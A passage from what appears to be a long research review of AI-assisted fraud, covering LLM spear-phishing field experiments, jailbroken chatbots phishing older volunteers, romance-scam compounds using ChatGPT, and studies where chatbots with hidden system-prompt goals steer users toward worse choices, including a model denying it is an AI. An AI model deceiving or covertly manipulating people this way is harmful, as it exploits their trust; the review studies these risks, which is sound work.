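Personalisation raised the click rate very little among people with long profiles. They don't seem to have been more careful in general, because their click rate across the two generic emails was 5.5%, the same as for people with short profiles.

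Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing them and drifting off the subject, whereas they repeated the few concrete facts in short ones. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the median email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of the words in other profiles. The recipients may also matter, because a professor with a long web page probably gets many invitations from strangers and ignores most of them.

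Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, found that adding accurate details about the recipient made people more likely to say they would open a phishing link. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, and GPT-4o used the answers to write simulated phishing emails at four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace. The highest added the person's name, job title and duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. The odds that participants said they would open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. Details that were wrong, vague or out of place made participants suspicious.

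These participants knew they were looking at phishing and only said what they would do. They had also supplied the facts themselves, whereas the Braunschweig models gathered theirs from web pages and sometimes mixed up people with similar names. The two results are consistent if a few correct details help but using more scraped details gives the model more chances to get something wrong.

### Why other experiments found such different rates

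In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported far higher click rates. They divided 101 people into four groups of about 25. In the group that received a generic email adapted from real spam, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that a model researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when people could correct the model's work.

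The human experts wrote a single email, about a research collaboration, for their whole group. The result therefore shows a model matching a well-targeted group email, though it is often read as a model matching human experts at spear phishing. In Braunschweig, where the human writer addressed each target separately, the human did much better than the model. The groups in the study with the experts were also small, and a rate of 54% among about 25 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

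Recruitment probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 10%. Heiding and colleagues recruited participants through flyers and university mailing lists and offered them a $5 gift card. Participants stated their affiliation and field, which helped the software find the right person. They expected "targeted marketing emails", so a message from a stranger about their own research was close to what they had signed up for. The staff in Braunschweig had not volunteered and could not opt out. A week before the first phishing email, they received training material and were told to delete anything suspicious.

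The click rates for generic emails give a rough idea of how much the audience mattered. About 12% of Heiding's participants clicked on one, three times the rate in Braunschweig, even though neither email was personalised. The model may account for some of the remaining difference between the studies, since Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far more capable than the models used in Braunschweig.

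Delivery doesn't explain the difference. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails from newly bought domains through ordinary spam filters. Czybik and colleagues had their server put on the university filter's safe list, which should have raised their click rate if it had any effect. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged one of 3,949 emails. Both teams wrote as outsiders, and in Heiding's study an unfamiliar sender was the most common reason for suspicion.

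In September 2025, Reuters published a third test, run with Heiding. Reporters generated several dozen phishing emails with chatbots and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. The participants were 108 unpaid older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California, who had agreed to join a study of emails. About 11% of them clicked.

That figure counts people, each of whom received up to three emails, so it isn't directly comparable to Braunschweig's 10.0%. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of the 268 emails drew clicks, or 4.5%. This is close to the rate for generic phishing in Braunschweig, as expected, since the older volunteers also received shared templates rather than emails written for them. Reuters mentions a similar rate from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their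 employees with 5.8% of the test emails they sent.

The test therefore provides little evidence about personalised phishing. It also can't show whether older people are easier to deceive, because it had no younger group for comparison. Choosing the nine most convincing emails probably raised the click rate, but telling the volunteers that the study was about emails probably lowered it.

### From a click to a loss

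A click shows that someone opened the email and thought the link worth following. To lose money, that person normally still has to enter a password, open a file or make a payment, and may notice something wrong before doing so. In all three experiments the link led to a page about the study, so the researchers could not see who would have continued.

Some people click out of curiosity. Only 19 of the 498 people who clicked in Braunschweig completed a follow-up survey, but those who had received the models' personalised emails rated curiosity highest among their reasons. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the Reuters test couldn't explain why, since he didn't need the discount it offered. The previous Christmas, he had given his card details in a real scam to pay a supposed delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

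Click rates can also miss harm. A victim might reply to the email or call the number in it without clicking the link. When the victim is an employee, as in Braunschweig, a stolen password may harm the employer more than the person who was deceived.

### The economics

Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and put the cost of about 50 hours on a rented graphics processor at $100. The total of $120 for 4,010 emails is just under $0.03 each, the figure in their abstract. Their introduction mentions a budget of $150 for 3,310 recipients, or about $0.045 each. They don't break down the $150, which may be a rounded-up budget, so the lower figure is better supported.

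A thousand personalised emails cost $30 at $0.03 each and produce about 100 clicks, or $0.30 per click. A thousand generic emails produce about 39 clicks, so personalisation adds about 61, at $0.49 per extra click. In the fairer comparison with people who had public information, personalisation adds about 45 clicks, at $0.66 each. If each email costs $0.045 instead, those 45 extra clicks cost $1 each.

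The human writer would need 117 hours to write a thousand emails, which would get about 242 clicks, or one click for every 29 minutes of work. Each click would cost nearly $17 at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use, and $1.08 at their global average of $2.25 an hour. A model's advantage is therefore much smaller where labour is very cheap, though skilled writers may be hard to find at that wage.

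To get from clicks to profit, Heiding and colleagues estimate the expected revenue from one email as

revenue = m · p · q

where m is the money from a successful fraud, p is the chance of a click, and q is the chance that a click leads to a payment. They set m at $136, from industry estimates. They found no credible figure for q, so they borrowed three from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, with a median of 2.35%. With the median and their own 54% click rate, an automated email earns about $1.72. With the Braunschweig rate of 10.0%, it earns $0.32.

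The difference matters because someone has to build the software first. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this takes 260 hours of an engineer's time and costs $16,120. After accounting for running costs, they calculate that a criminal facing the global average wage would need to target 9,878 people to break even at the median value of q. With the Braunschweig click rate, the same calculation gives about 70,000 people. Criminals who copy or reuse an existing tool would need far fewer targets.

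For someone who already has the software, personalising a thousand emails costs about $30 and adds about 45 clicks. If a successful fraud brings in $136, personalisation breaks even when about one in 200 of the extra clicks leads to a payment. That rate is slightly below the lowest one Heiding and colleagues considered, so personalisation is probably worth the money, but the margin could be thin.

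Their headline claim, that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, deserves more caution. They assume a human expert spends 30 minutes on each email, but in their experiment one expert-written email served the whole group of 24. That works out to little more than a minute per recipient, about the time they assume for each automated email. Automation does have an advantage when the targets have little in common, because one email will not suit them all.

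### Older models and current ones

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The Braunschweig models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and ran on a single graphics processor. Czybik and colleagues consider their 10.0% a lower bound because the models were small and because the staff had been through training and knew that phishing was coming. In a small trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, but the researchers did not measure whether better profiles led to more clicks.

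They treat the human writer's 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. This seems too low, because the writer had seven minutes per person, and a current model could read far more than five web pages and check that they all concern the same person. Progress was already fast between 2023 and 2024, when the share of automated emails that Heiding and colleagues judged ready to send unchanged rose from 25% to 71%.

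Better prose alone may not add many clicks. GPT-4o was much more capable than the small models, but its generic survey invitation did no better than an ordinary password notice. The small models' emails did well because they were about something the recipient might care about. Gains from newer models are more likely to come from finding the right facts and leaving out the wrong ones, which is where the Braunschweig system was weakest.

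The small models ran entirely on the researchers' own hardware, so no AI company could refuse a request, notice a pattern of misuse or close an account. This gives criminals an advantage they wouldn't have with a stronger commercial chatbot.

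## Can a model run a long romance or investment scam?

A phishing email only has to convince its reader to click, but some of the most costly frauds depend on keeping the victim's trust through weeks of conversation. A language model can now carry on the friendly part of that conversation. In the real operations that investigators have described in most detail, though, people still do much of the work, especially when it is time to collect the money, and many of these people are captives.

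The main example is romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional bond over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Many people call this "pig butchering", but Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) avoid that name in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* because it dehumanises the victims. They divide the scam into three stages: contact, trust-building and extraction.

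Workers make contact by sending texts that look like they were meant for someone else, or by approaching people from fake dating and social media profiles. In the first few exchanges, they find out the target's age, job, family, daily routine and investing experience. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or stay suspicious. They ask the promising ones to move to an encrypted messaging app, where the dating site or social network can no longer monitor the conversation.

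Building trust takes weeks or months. The worker plays someone attractive and well off, writes often, shares the target's interests and brings up investing only gradually. One victim told the researchers about refusing for a long time to invest. The scammer praised this caution and apologised for causing any discomfort. He then asked for help managing his own account, and later talked about moving to the same city and building a life together.

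In the extraction stage, senior staff take over the chat. They lead the victim to a fraudulent trading platform that displays invented profits and often allows a small, real withdrawal at first. They then press the victim to invest larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand fees or claim that the account is frozen. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. One former worker had heard that a copy of such a platform costs little more than $200, so most of the effort goes into the conversation.

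### Who does the talking

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam industry insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most had worked in scam compounds, which are guarded sites in South-East Asia where crime syndicates house their staff. Many of the staff came for a promised job and could not leave. The interviewees were 115 low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 others such as team leaders, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they are not a random sample of the industry.

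In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on contact and trust-building, typing from scripts and detailed playbooks. The other 13% handled extraction, money laundering, technology and management. The 87% figure comes from this division alone, although the paper's abstract presents it as a fact about scam labour in general. Splitting the work this way seems common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers between staff.

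The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to improve the tone of a draft, translate, or write replies to victims' messages. One worker who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because it could translate in different emotional tones. Fewer than 35% described more automated uses, such as generating opening messages or helping one worker handle several chats at once.

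None of them reported a model running the whole trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying an AI company to use its models. They also said that extraction was too important to leave to software, since it is short and a mistake can waste weeks of work.

### The seven-day experiment

To find out whether a model could do the trust-building, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people each chat with two strangers for seven days, using only text messages on WhatsApp. One stranger was a person and the other a model, but the participants believed both were people. The participants came from one university's community and its networks, lived in 12 countries and mostly had degrees. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day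 with each partner.

The model and the human partners both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. In the early days they covered topics like food, hobbies and childhood memories. On the fourth day the model pretended to be ill to win sympathy. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o summarised each day's chat so that the conversation could refer back to it. Other software delayed the replies and made them look like casual texting. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training.

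At the end, participants rated statements about each partner, such as "I felt a sense of connection", from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the ratings into an overall trust score, which was higher for the model (p = 0.007). If participants really trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand. The model's advantage was clearest in emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability and on trust in online conversation, but those differences could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076 and p = 0.085). Participants sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages.

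On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. When the model asked, 46% complied, compared with 18% when a human partner asked.

Those percentages represent ten people who installed the model's app and four who installed the human partner's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but on an exact test for paired answers, it is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's.

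The requests also differed in that the human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app. The model's invented character claimed to have worked on the app and had first mentioned it two days earlier. Some participants may have found a productivity app more useful, or installed it as a favour to someone they believed had helped make it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from greater trust.

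The trust scores don't have this problem, but they depend on who the human partners were. The partners were university staff who had brief training and chatted as part of their ordinary duties. Workers in scam compounds have months of practice and face punishment for missing quotas, and the researchers accept that real scammers would probably do better than the staff did. The result therefore shows that a model can win more trust than briefly trained staff, but not that it can outperform a professional scammer.

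Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew because they lacked time or interest. People also escape real scams by losing interest, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to keep chatting. If none of the ten would have installed either app, the installation rates among all 32 would be 31% for the model and 13% for the human partners.

Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a reason for trust that the target of a wrong-number text lacks. Installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than transferring one's savings. However, Gressel and colleagues note that their participants probably knew more about technology than a typical victim does, so the deception might work better on other people.

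The experiment does support the more basic claim that a model from early 2025 could pose as a friend for a week without most people catching it. Some participants had doubts, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. One asked their partner directly whether he was using AI to answer. The model replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the signs may also have been noticeable all along to anyone with a reason to look for them.

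### Automation in real operations

OpenAI can read what scammers type into ChatGPT. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation OpenAI named "Date Bait", which very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating and escort service and aimed them at men interested in subjects such as golf and yachts. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted.

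The chatbot then sent him to the messaging app Telegram, where he received both automated replies and messages from human operators using ChatGPT. After more flirting, the receptionist character handed him over to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of increasingly expensive "tasks", such as putting down a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented further fees to obtain one large payment, which they called the "kill", and then blocked him.

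This scam combined a romance scam with a task scam, in which victims pay to unlock rewards that don't exist. It involved no fake investment, but its division of labour was similar to that described in the compound interviews. Software handled the first contact with many men, and people pressured victims to pay. The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and producing daily reports that estimated how much each victim could still pay.

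OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Workers may exaggerate their results to supervisors, and OpenAI can miss what they do with other tools. OpenAI also thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded, so the chatbot may explain only part of the scam's success.

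The same report describes scammers who posed as law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT most often to translate, and sometimes asked for a reply in the style of a lawyer.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, describes a second romance network, probably based in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet. Some of its members used dating profiles to build trust before suggesting investments in cryptocurrency or gold, which is romance-baiting in the strict sense. Others pretended to be police officers collecting fines, or offered fake gambling bonuses. OpenAI says they used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to forge documents, but does not mention an automated receptionist. The evidence again comes from the scammers' own messages, which suggest hundreds of targets and individual losses of thousands of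 dollars. Some users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and a few conversations mentioned attempts to escape.

*Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television series "FRONTLINE", describes the experience of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. He pretended to be a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people while supervisors walked around with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so most of them can have received little more than an opening message.

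He used software built on American AI models, mainly ChatGPT and Gemini. According to AP, such software can generate automated replies, help develop believable characters and track each worker's performance. It also has legitimate uses. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by C4ADS, the security nonprofit that worked with AP, traces a network of little-known companies that built these models into tools for scam operations. One tool C4ADS examined combines four translation services based on language models and covers more than 100 languages. These tools let one captive worker deal with far more people than he could without them, but they had not replaced him.

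A more automated case came to light in September 2026. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reported Anthropic's finding that scammers had created entire dating apps, where more than 4,700 AI characters had interacted with about 25,000 people. On a fake app, the scammers control everything the user sees, including who else appears to be a member. Some of the 25,000 people may not have lost any money.

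Video calls are another reason to employ people. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used face-swapping software for short calls to reassure victims. But scam operators also seem to want real faces. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes an advertisement from late October for a "model" to work night shifts in Pakistan for $4,000 to $5,000 a month. A security analyst who has reviewed thousands of scam job advertisements says these details are typical signs of recruitment for romance-scam video calls.

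### Captive workers or software

The insiders' claim that trafficked labour is cheaper than a model may already be out of date. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) measured the cost of having AI agents run romance scams in a simulated online environment. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. Very small models could not run the scams on their own, and safeguards stopped the leading commercial models from running them.

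That last result probably differs from the insiders' daily use of ChatGPT because their requests reveal less of the scam. A worker who asks for a warmer translation of a message reveals very little, and when Gressel and colleagues tested commercial content filters on romance-baiting dialogues, the filters correctly flagged none. An agent that runs the whole scam needs instructions that make its purpose much more obvious.

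A simulation can show what the messages cost, but not whether real people would send money. If syndicates keep reserving extraction for their best staff, automation would mainly reduce the cost of contact and trust-building. Besides saving money, automation would help syndicates avoid the police, who can raid a building full of captive workers more easily than they can find a model running on a rented computer. Cheaper conversation would also give scammers less reason to drop targets with modest savings or slow replies.

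### What people lose

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the main official source on losses, covers complaints people made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. It is the first edition to give a figure for AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Of the 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

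| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other abuses of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

Business email compromise means breaking into or imitating business email accounts to divert payments. The FBI files each complaint under a single type of crime, so a romance-baiting case that ended in a fake investment may well be counted in the investment row. Even the FBI's full breakdown of AI complaints by type covers only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves out about two-fifths of the complaints and a tenth of the money.

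People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and reported losses of $352 million. They lost an average of about $112,000 per complaint, compared with $40,000 for all AI-related complaints.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to artificial intelligence, so the $893 million does not measure harm by language models. The FBI's examples include chat messages and profiles, but also cloned voices of relatives in distress, fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment, and voice manipulation in job interviews. A complaint about a bogus fund that advertised "AI trading" would also count, even if people had written every message.

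Even so, the count is probably too low. Someone who has spent two months writing to a supposed girlfriend can't know that a worker in Myanmar pasted her replies from ChatGPT. The FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many people also never report a fraud. AP cites an estimate by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that fraud cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024, about twelve times what people reported to the FBI for that year.

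The compound interviews suggest that the gap could be large. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI says that organised groups in South-East Asia using forced labour commit most of it. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) gives an estimate of $10 billion a year for all scams from the region's fraud centres. If ChatGPT is as common in the compounds as the 34 insiders indicated, a language model played some part in most of the $7.2 billion. The full $7.2 billion is eight times the FBI's total for losses involving AI of any kind.

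However, a model can play a part in a scam without causing the loss. Syndicates ran these scams before they had ChatGPT, and many victims would presumably have paid even if the messages had been clumsier. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and almost all of that rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Losses then took three years to double again.

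## Can a model manipulate people's choices in a conversation?

The retired woman knows the chatbot belongs to her bank and may trust it for that reason. Unlike a romance scammer, the bank doesn't have to pretend to be someone else. It only has to hide what it has told the chatbot to achieve. In experiments, chatbots with such hidden goals do change what people choose, at least when the choice is hypothetical or costs a dollar or two. Also telling the chatbot to use manipulative tactics often makes little further difference.

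In the largest test, a set of nine experiments at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues studied how the company's model Gemini 3 Pro influenced people. They recruited 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. About a third considered a public policy, a third an investment and a third a food supplement.

### The DeepMind experiments

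Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

- The "tactics" chatbot had a system prompt with a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and an instruction to use particular manipulative tactics.
- The "goal-only" chatbot had a hidden goal but no instruction about tactics. Its prompt told it not to deceive the participant or invent information.
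- The third group had no chatbot and turned over cards with short written arguments.

The cards were as one-sided as the chatbots. In the finance experiments, for example, the cards gave three reasons to buy the fund the researchers were promoting and three to avoid its rival. Conversations with the chatbots lasted at least five exchanges.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again. Those who had started opposed to the chatbot's goal counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who had started on its side, or at exactly 50, counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who began at 40, mildly against a policy, and talked to a chatbot that also opposed it had to reach 20 or lower to count as having strengthened their belief.

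The researchers also tested whether people would act on their opinions. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They then received an extra dollar, which they could keep or stake on the division they had chosen. The researchers told them a staked dollar might double, stay the same or halve. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one that didn't, and could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, and the researchers debriefed everyone at the end.

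### The results

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 502 people who had preferred the other fund talked to the tactics chatbot. Of these, 327 switched to the fund it favoured and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. Among the 435 comparable people who saw cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or about 3.4. In the chatbot group 65% switched, compared with 35% of those who saw cards, so switching was slightly less than twice as common, not 3.4 times as common.

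An odds ratio of 1 means the chatbot and the cards did equally well. The asterisks below mark ratios whose 95% confidence interval includes 1, so there may have been no difference. The figures are from the latest version of the paper, in which Akbulut and colleagues corrected a data error.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal-only chatbot | Tactics chatbot | Odds ratio, goal-only | Odds ratio, tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
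| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Finance: strengthened preference | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
| Finance: staked the extra dollar | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25* | 1.25* |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79* | 1.42 |
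| Health: strengthened preference | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04* |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02* | 1.16* |

Both chatbots changed opinions more than they changed what people did with their money. The only clear effect on money was in finance, where about 10 more people in every hundred staked their dollar after talking to the tactics chatbot than after seeing the cards. Signing the policy petition cost nothing, and more people signed it after talking to a chatbot (40% with the tactics chatbot and 39% with the goal-only one, compared with 34% with cards).

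By odds ratio, the chatbots had the strongest effects in finance and the weakest in health, partly because of the cards. The tactics chatbot strengthened the preferences of 49% of people in finance, fewer than in policy (56%) or health (59%). The finance ratio is high because the finance cards, written in the style of analysts' comments, strengthened the preferences of only 17%. The health cards, which looked like reviews by other users, strengthened preferences as often as the tactics chatbot did. Switching is better evidence that finance was different, because the tactics chatbot also had its highest absolute switching rate there.

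The goal-only chatbot strengthened people's preferences about supplements less than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and less knowledgeable than those in the other experiments. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its prompt, which would make the conversation dull.

Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health topics, they were more likely to sign up, donate or pay, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A test on British or American volunteers may therefore not predict well how a chatbot would affect people elsewhere.

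### Using tactics and changing minds

Propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (how much people change) turned out to be only loosely connected. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model check every chatbot reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics:

- appealing to fear
- appealing to guilt
- maligning a group of people
- pressing the person to conform
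- creating false urgency or scarcity
- making false promises
- making the person doubt their own perception
- making the person doubt the people and institutions around them

The tactics chatbot used at least one of these in 30.3% of its replies, and the goal-only chatbot in 8.8%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore sometimes manipulated people without being told to, though it had a goal to push. In separate conversations with simulated users, where its only task was to help the user decide, the rate was 1.9%.

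The tactics chatbot used these methods more than three times as often as the goal-only chatbot, but their results in the policy experiments did not differ significantly on any measure. Across all three subjects, the two chatbots differed on three of twelve measures: strengthened preferences in finance and both belief measures in health. The biggest gap was in health, where 55% of participants switched supplements after talking to the tactics chatbot and 41% after talking to the goal-only one. The tactics may not be the reason, because the researchers didn't count them in the health conversations. Participants in the health experiments also rated the tactics chatbot as more helpful and less repetitive.

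The retired woman's bank could tell its chatbot to favour the bank's own fund, forbid it to lie, and perhaps still get most of the effect of ordering it to frighten her. That system prompt would look harmless to an inspector. She would also be unlikely to notice the difference. Policy participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision, and the tactics chatbot averaged 3.50 and the goal-only chatbot 3.64.

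Whether the goal-only chatbot manipulated people depends on the definition of manipulation. More than 90% of its replies contained none of the eight tactics. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. But the chatbot hid its purpose and gave only one side, which philosophers who consider hidden influence the core of manipulation would find objectionable even if every sentence was true.

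People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. No individual tactic was significantly associated with signing a petition or donating.

Appeals to fear may be associated with failure because chatbots use them mainly when someone is already resisting, not because they backfire. To find out what each tactic does, researchers would have to randomly choose which conversations include it.

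The counts of tactics are also rough. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on examples chosen to be clear. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Domain experts agreed with it only slightly more than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they agreed with the ordinary raters even less. Such errors tend to make real links between a tactic and its results look weaker, so some tactics may matter more than the correlations suggest. The comparison of outcomes between the two chatbots is unaffected because it didn't depend on the judge.

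### Conversation as well as manipulation

Comparing a chatbot with a set of cards tests the effect of conversation along with the effect of manipulation. A chatbot can answer questions and explain an unfamiliar term, and people may change their minds because they understand the choice better. Akbulut and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for the finance results. They had no group of real people talking to a chatbot that had been given no goal, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference from the cards came from steering.

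It is also unclear whether the participants who followed the chatbot made bad decisions. In some finance conversations it recommended the steady fund, which may have suited them. Staking the extra dollar was a fairly good bet, because a success earned a dollar and a failure cost 50 cents. It would have lost money on average only if failures were more than twice as likely as successes. Participants staked the dollar on their own final plan, so the higher rate of staking after a conversation may reflect confidence in that plan more than obedience to the chatbot.

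The small stakes and artificial setting could have made manipulation look more or less effective than it would be in real life. People may agree to things for a dollar that they would refuse if their savings were involved. In the policy experiments, they also couldn't leave the browser window to check a claim, whereas the retired woman could phone her daughter. On the other hand, a real bank could talk to her for months, remember her worries and keep adjusting the system prompt until sales rose. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of the research, King (2026) warns that behaviour in this controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. DeepMind still uses such tests to judge whether a model is approaching a risk threshold, because trying to cause real harm to participants would be unethical.

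### Chatbots that recommend the worse option

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Unlike DeepMind's, it included a neutral chatbot for comparison and options that the researchers had designed to be harmful. The 233 participants each discussed three imaginary decisions with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

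Every decision had one good option and three bad ones. The bad purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that went over the budget, and one with a low initial price and continuing subscription fees. The bad ways of handling a personal problem were withdrawing from it, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

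The neutral chatbot tried to help the user. A manipulative chatbot secretly aimed for one bad option. Its prompt awarded it 100 points for that option, 50 for another bad one and none for the good one. A third chatbot had the same secret aim and a list of established manipulation strategies, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

In the financial decisions, people moved to a bad option, or from one bad option to another, about 61% of the time with the manipulative chatbot. With the neutral chatbot, they did so 28% of the time according to the paper's main text and 36% according to its abstract. In the personal decisions, the rates were 42.3% with the manipulative chatbot and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial decisions, people also moved from a poor choice to a better one in 31.7% of cases with the neutral chatbot, compared with 5.3% with the manipulative one.

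Having a conversation can't by itself explain the difference here, because everyone had one. But the difference still reflects bad advice as well as manipulation. Someone who asks a chatbot which fitness tracker to buy may follow a confident recommendation for the wrong one, even without any pressure or appeal to emotion.

The list of strategies added almost nothing. With it, people moved to a bad option in 59.6% of the financial cases and 41.5% of the personal ones. But even the chatbot without the list knew the participant's personality traits and was told to consider the related vulnerabilities before choosing an approach. The experiment therefore shows that a list of named tactics adds little when a model is already looking for weaknesses. This is a narrower claim than Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to influence people. DeepMind's goal-only chatbot,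 which was told not to deceive anyone, is better evidence that an innocent-looking goal can have much of the same effect.

The list did make the chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. When participants in the financial group gave their general impressions, 28.9% of those who had talked to the chatbot with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the manipulative chatbot without the list and none for the neutral one. Among participants making personal decisions, fewer than one in ten mentioned such signs with any chatbot. Most users of each chatbot considered it helpful, including 86.8% of those who had asked the manipulative chatbot without the list about a purchase.

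These participants played an imaginary user with a prepared question, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with mental or physical illnesses to protect them, and some of those people might have been easier to influence. The statistical tests treat the 699 decisions as independent, although each person made three of them. This overstates the precision of the results, but the differences between the chatbots are probably too large for this error to explain.

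### A broader but weaker measure

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, October 2026) examines which kind of pressure works best and how long its effect lasts. In the study, 120 people each completed twelve tasks with chatbot replies that were either neutral or used one of four kinds of pressure: appeals to authority, emotional urgency, claims that most people agree, and appeals to the common good.

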